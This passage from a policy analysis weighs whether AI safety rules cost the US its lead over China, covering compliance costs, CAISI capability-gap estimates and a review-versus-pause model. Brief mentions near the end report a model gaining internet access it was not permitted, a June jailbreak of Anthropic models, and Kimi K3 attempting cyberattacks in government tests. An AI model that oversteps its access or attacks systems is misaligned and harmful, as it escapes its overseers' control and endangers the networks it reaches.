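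The makeup of domestic industry explains a good deal about which companies the rules burden. Most models trained with more than 10^25 operations are American or Chinese, so the EU's systemic-risk duties fall mainly on foreign companies. The high-risk rules would cover thousands of European companies that make machinery, medical devices or business software. The Omnibus eased the high-risk rules and left the systemic-risk duties alone, as one would expect from a government trying to help its own companies. The South Korean threshold fits the same pattern.

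That explanation has an obvious weakness. The American government had been pressing the EU to go easier on American technology companies, which gave the EU a strong reason to weaken exactly the duties it kept. Legislators may have kept them partly because Mythos had alarmed governments in April 2026, during the Omnibus negotiations. The interests of domestic industry also can't explain China's rules, the strictest of which fall on Chinese companies. The wish to control information explains them much better.

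Legal tradition affects both the rules and the language officials use to justify them. The EU passed the Omnibus under Article 114 of its founding treaty, which lets it harmonise national laws to support the single market, and relied mainly on the same article for the AI Act. Officials therefore have to present even a safety rule as helping the market work. Biden had a similar problem when he used a defence production law to demand safety reports. In both cases the language partly reflects which legal power was available, so it doesn't reliably show what officials wanted.

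The choice of legal power can also affect a law's content. Crum cites Almada and Radu, who argue that the AI Act relies on a template from product safety law that is poorly suited to fundamental rights. Mügge's earlier article, *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), describes security motives entering fields of EU regulation that commercial motives had long dominated. China's regulators issue narrow rules quickly and revise them often, an approach they call "small, fast, flexible", while Britain prefers to leave AI to the regulators that already oversee medicine, finance and other fields.

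Timing may matter as much as any of these. EU negotiators settled the duties on systemic risk five weeks after the Bletchley summit, when worry about catastrophic risk was high and before the Draghi report. British ministers promised their bill in July 2024, four months before Trump won the election, and hadn't written it when the political mood changed. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in a day, and British ministers only had to put off introducing their bill. Removing the EU's duties would have required a proposal from the Commission and approval from both Parliament and the Council.

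## Whether safety rules cost a country its position

The race argument against AI rules depends on the rules slowing a country's companies enough to matter, but people who make it seldom say how many months a particular rule would delay them. On the available figures, a 30-day review before each release would shorten the United States' lead of roughly six months by about one month. Rules that stop development can shorten it much more, because their delays add up.

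### China regulated early and still caught up

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's record refutes the idea that a country has to choose between regulating AI and competing in it. China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, then rules on deepfakes, and added its compulsory tests for generative models in 2023. At that point China's best models were far behind American ones, and the gap looked likely to widen. But by early 2025 DeepSeek had a model good enough that American technology shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

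Sheehan thinks capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up. He also thinks Chinese regulators got better at their jobs. When they first met companies to discuss algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. After years of designing tests and reviewing the results, they now enforce the rules faster and more sensibly. If he is right, inexperience caused some of the early delays.

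We can learn little from China's experience about a law that would stop training. China's tests mostly covered political content, and they delayed the release of chatbots more than the building of models. A company waiting for approval could keep training its next model, because the rules exempt internal use.

Chinese developers could also learn from the leader. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*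 (2026). Distillation doesn't fully explain the narrowing gap, since analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) also credit efficiency. But the leading country has nobody ahead of it to copy, so it may find it harder to make up lost time.

We also can't know whether China would have caught up sooner without the rules. But its record counts against the strongest version of the race argument, that a country with heavy AI rules is bound to fall behind.

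### What the rules cost in money

Broad product rules and controls on frontier models have very different costs. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to a high-risk system costing about €170,000. Verifying compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small company deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the higher estimates counted AI outside the high-risk rules and assumed that companies had no existing quality controls. No one can settle the dispute from experience yet, because most of the high-risk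 duties haven't begun and, as *The EU AI Act* (Slaughter and May, 2026) explains, the Act's general enforcement framework began only in August 2026.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance for the most capable models would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find them cheap, but its estimate was for the European Parliament's version of the duties, the most demanding one under negotiation.

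California's SB 53 probably costs large developers even less, since it mainly requires documents that most of them were already publishing. This estimate is based on the text of the law, not on company spending data.

Broad rules are a greater threat to small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have mishandled people's data, but losing so many still did real harm. Controls on frontier models don't apply to such companies if legislators set the threshold high enough. South Korea's duty, for example, covered no existing model when it took effect.

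Broad rules have also delayed AI products in Europe. Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months late and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld some Llama models that could interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. None of these delays came from testing for catastrophic risk, and none stopped the companies from developing new products.

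A frontier developer may lose far more by delaying a release than by paying to comply. In the earlier example of a developer that had to pass a European test, the test cost $20 million, while holding back the model everywhere else cost $300 million in sales. The length of a delay therefore affects the race more than the cost of compliance does, and the size of that effect depends on the size of the lead.

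### How far ahead the United States is

When people say China is six months behind, they usually mean that its best model matches the best American model of six months ago. They could also mean that China needs another six months to reach today's American level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the second figure is a forecast and depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

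CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. Its method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The testers fit these values to all the results, then check when American models first reached DeepSeek's ability.

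On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, so developers couldn't train for them. On one private software test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44. On a public mathematics test, both scored 96. Good models get similar scores on easy tests, so a small gap in percentage points, such as the 2.7 points in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), can hide a gap of many months.

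| Estimate | Chinese models compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best models from 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall and 4 in cyber abilities |

The July estimate comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that British testers also saw the gap in cyber abilities shrink. They estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

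In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

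The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 alone differ by six months. A government that can measure its lead only this roughly would have trouble noticing the effect of a 30-day review.

### A review and a pause compared

Suppose the American lead is six months, as in CAISI's July estimate, and American developers finish a better model every six months. China matches each model six months after it is finished. The United States then introduces a review that delays every release by 30 days. Developers keep working on the next model during the review, and China's schedule doesn't change.

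The first American model comes out a month late, which cuts the lead in released models to five months. The second also comes out one month late, because its developer lost no working time during the first review, so the lead stays at five months.

The result is different if a rule stops all work on new models for a month in each generation. The second model then starts a month late and loses another month.

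| American model | Month of release with a review | Lead left | Month of release with a pause | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 months | 1 | 5 months |
| Second | 7 | 5 months | 8 | 4 months |
| Third | 13 | 5 months | 15 | 3 months |
| Fourth | 19 | 5 months | 22 | 2 months |

If the lead is *L* months and each delay lasts *d* months, a review leaves a lead of *L* − *d*, while a pause leaves *L* − *nd* after *n* models. With a six-month lead and one-month delays, the pause eliminates the lead at the sixth model. A 90-day review, as in the May draft of Trump's order, would reduce the lead to three months, where it would remain.

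A review before release also does not reduce the lead in models that companies have built but not released. That lead matters if the fear is that China will be first to use AI for weapons or for building better AI, since the developer and the government would already have the new model. The lead in released models matters more for sales.

The example would be too optimistic if the reviewers also barred the developer's own engineers from using the model. Companies increasingly use each model to help build the next, so a ban on internal use would work partly like a pause. Trump's order contains no such ban, but Amodei's proposed speed limit restricts internal use, so its delays could add up over several generations of models, as in the earlier example of 60-day and 90-day waits.

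The example may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that China's schedule is independent of America's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do alone from what they get out of American models, smuggled chips and espionage, and argues that the gap to estimate is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. If Chinese developers can't distill an American model until it is released, delaying the release delays them too. If half of each delay passed through to China in this way, a 30-day review would reduce the lead by only about two weeks.

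Amodei has accepted part of the race argument since at least February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that people who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". He suggested using export controls to build a two-year lead and spending perhaps six months of it on safety. Six months would use up the whole lead that CAISI estimated in July.

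Some people want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an international agreement. The race argument's premise that safety rules cost a country its position is sound for a slowdown that long, since no estimate gives the United States a lead of many years, but it is much weaker for a month of testing.

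### What else determines the lead

Access to chips probably affects the US lead over China more than any testing rule now under discussion. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said the time between its major models could stretch from six months to a year or more if November's new chip restrictions cut off its overseas computing power entirely. Each generation would then add at least six months to the total delay.

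Z.AI also missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have found ways around shortages before. Z.AI says a new design in GLM-5.4 lets it match models three or four times its size. Still, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the combined restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

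Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring America's lead over China in months misses its main advantage: it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI improves, a country can turn computing power into more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. On this view, the United States could slow the development of its best models somewhat and still do far more with AI than China.

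Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies compete with one another. If nine American companies shared the country's supply equally, each would have only as much as a unified Chinese project. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls on chips failed during a slowdown, so the effect of a safety rule on the country's position depends on how well the government enforces those controls.

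The United States also leads in capital. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites Caixin Global's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment in AI, and reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion across three years. The two countries are closer in talent, and Sheehan says China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. An immigration rule that kept those researchers out of American companies could set the United States back more than a month of safety testing would.

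### Rules that could protect a lead

Some safety rules could make a country's lead last longer. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once, without having to distill it from its answers to millions of questions. If the stolen model was America's best, America would immediately lose its six-month lead. Duties to protect weights, such as those in the EU's AI Act and the vetoed SB 1047, therefore serve both safety and competition.

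Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation although no law required it. But when a foreign government steals a model, the company suffers only part of the harm to the country, so it may spend too little on security. Strict security also slows research, because fewer researchers can use a model, and it doesn't protect open models.

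The claim that rules build trust is harder to test. Sheehan argues that many American proposals would simply let someone verify companies' claims about their models, and that this would increase public confidence and adoption. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues that clearer EU rules would strengthen trust, efficiency and competitiveness. Hospitals and banks may well be more willing to buy a model that outsiders have tested, since they could be sued if it failed.

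Consumers don't seem to need that reassurance. ChatGPT spread very quickly even though no American law required anyone to test it. Price can also matter more to businesses than safeguards. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 when it came out, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. There would be convincing evidence for the trust argument if cautious buyers adopted AI faster after a testing rule took effect than similar buyers did elsewhere. The EU's high-risk duties might eventually provide such evidence.

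Weak safety can also delay a company. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and the June jailbreak left Anthropic's customers without Mythos and Fable for about two weeks. A 30-day review that prevented that shutdown would have saved about half as much time as it took, but the reviewers would have had to find the jailbreak themselves.
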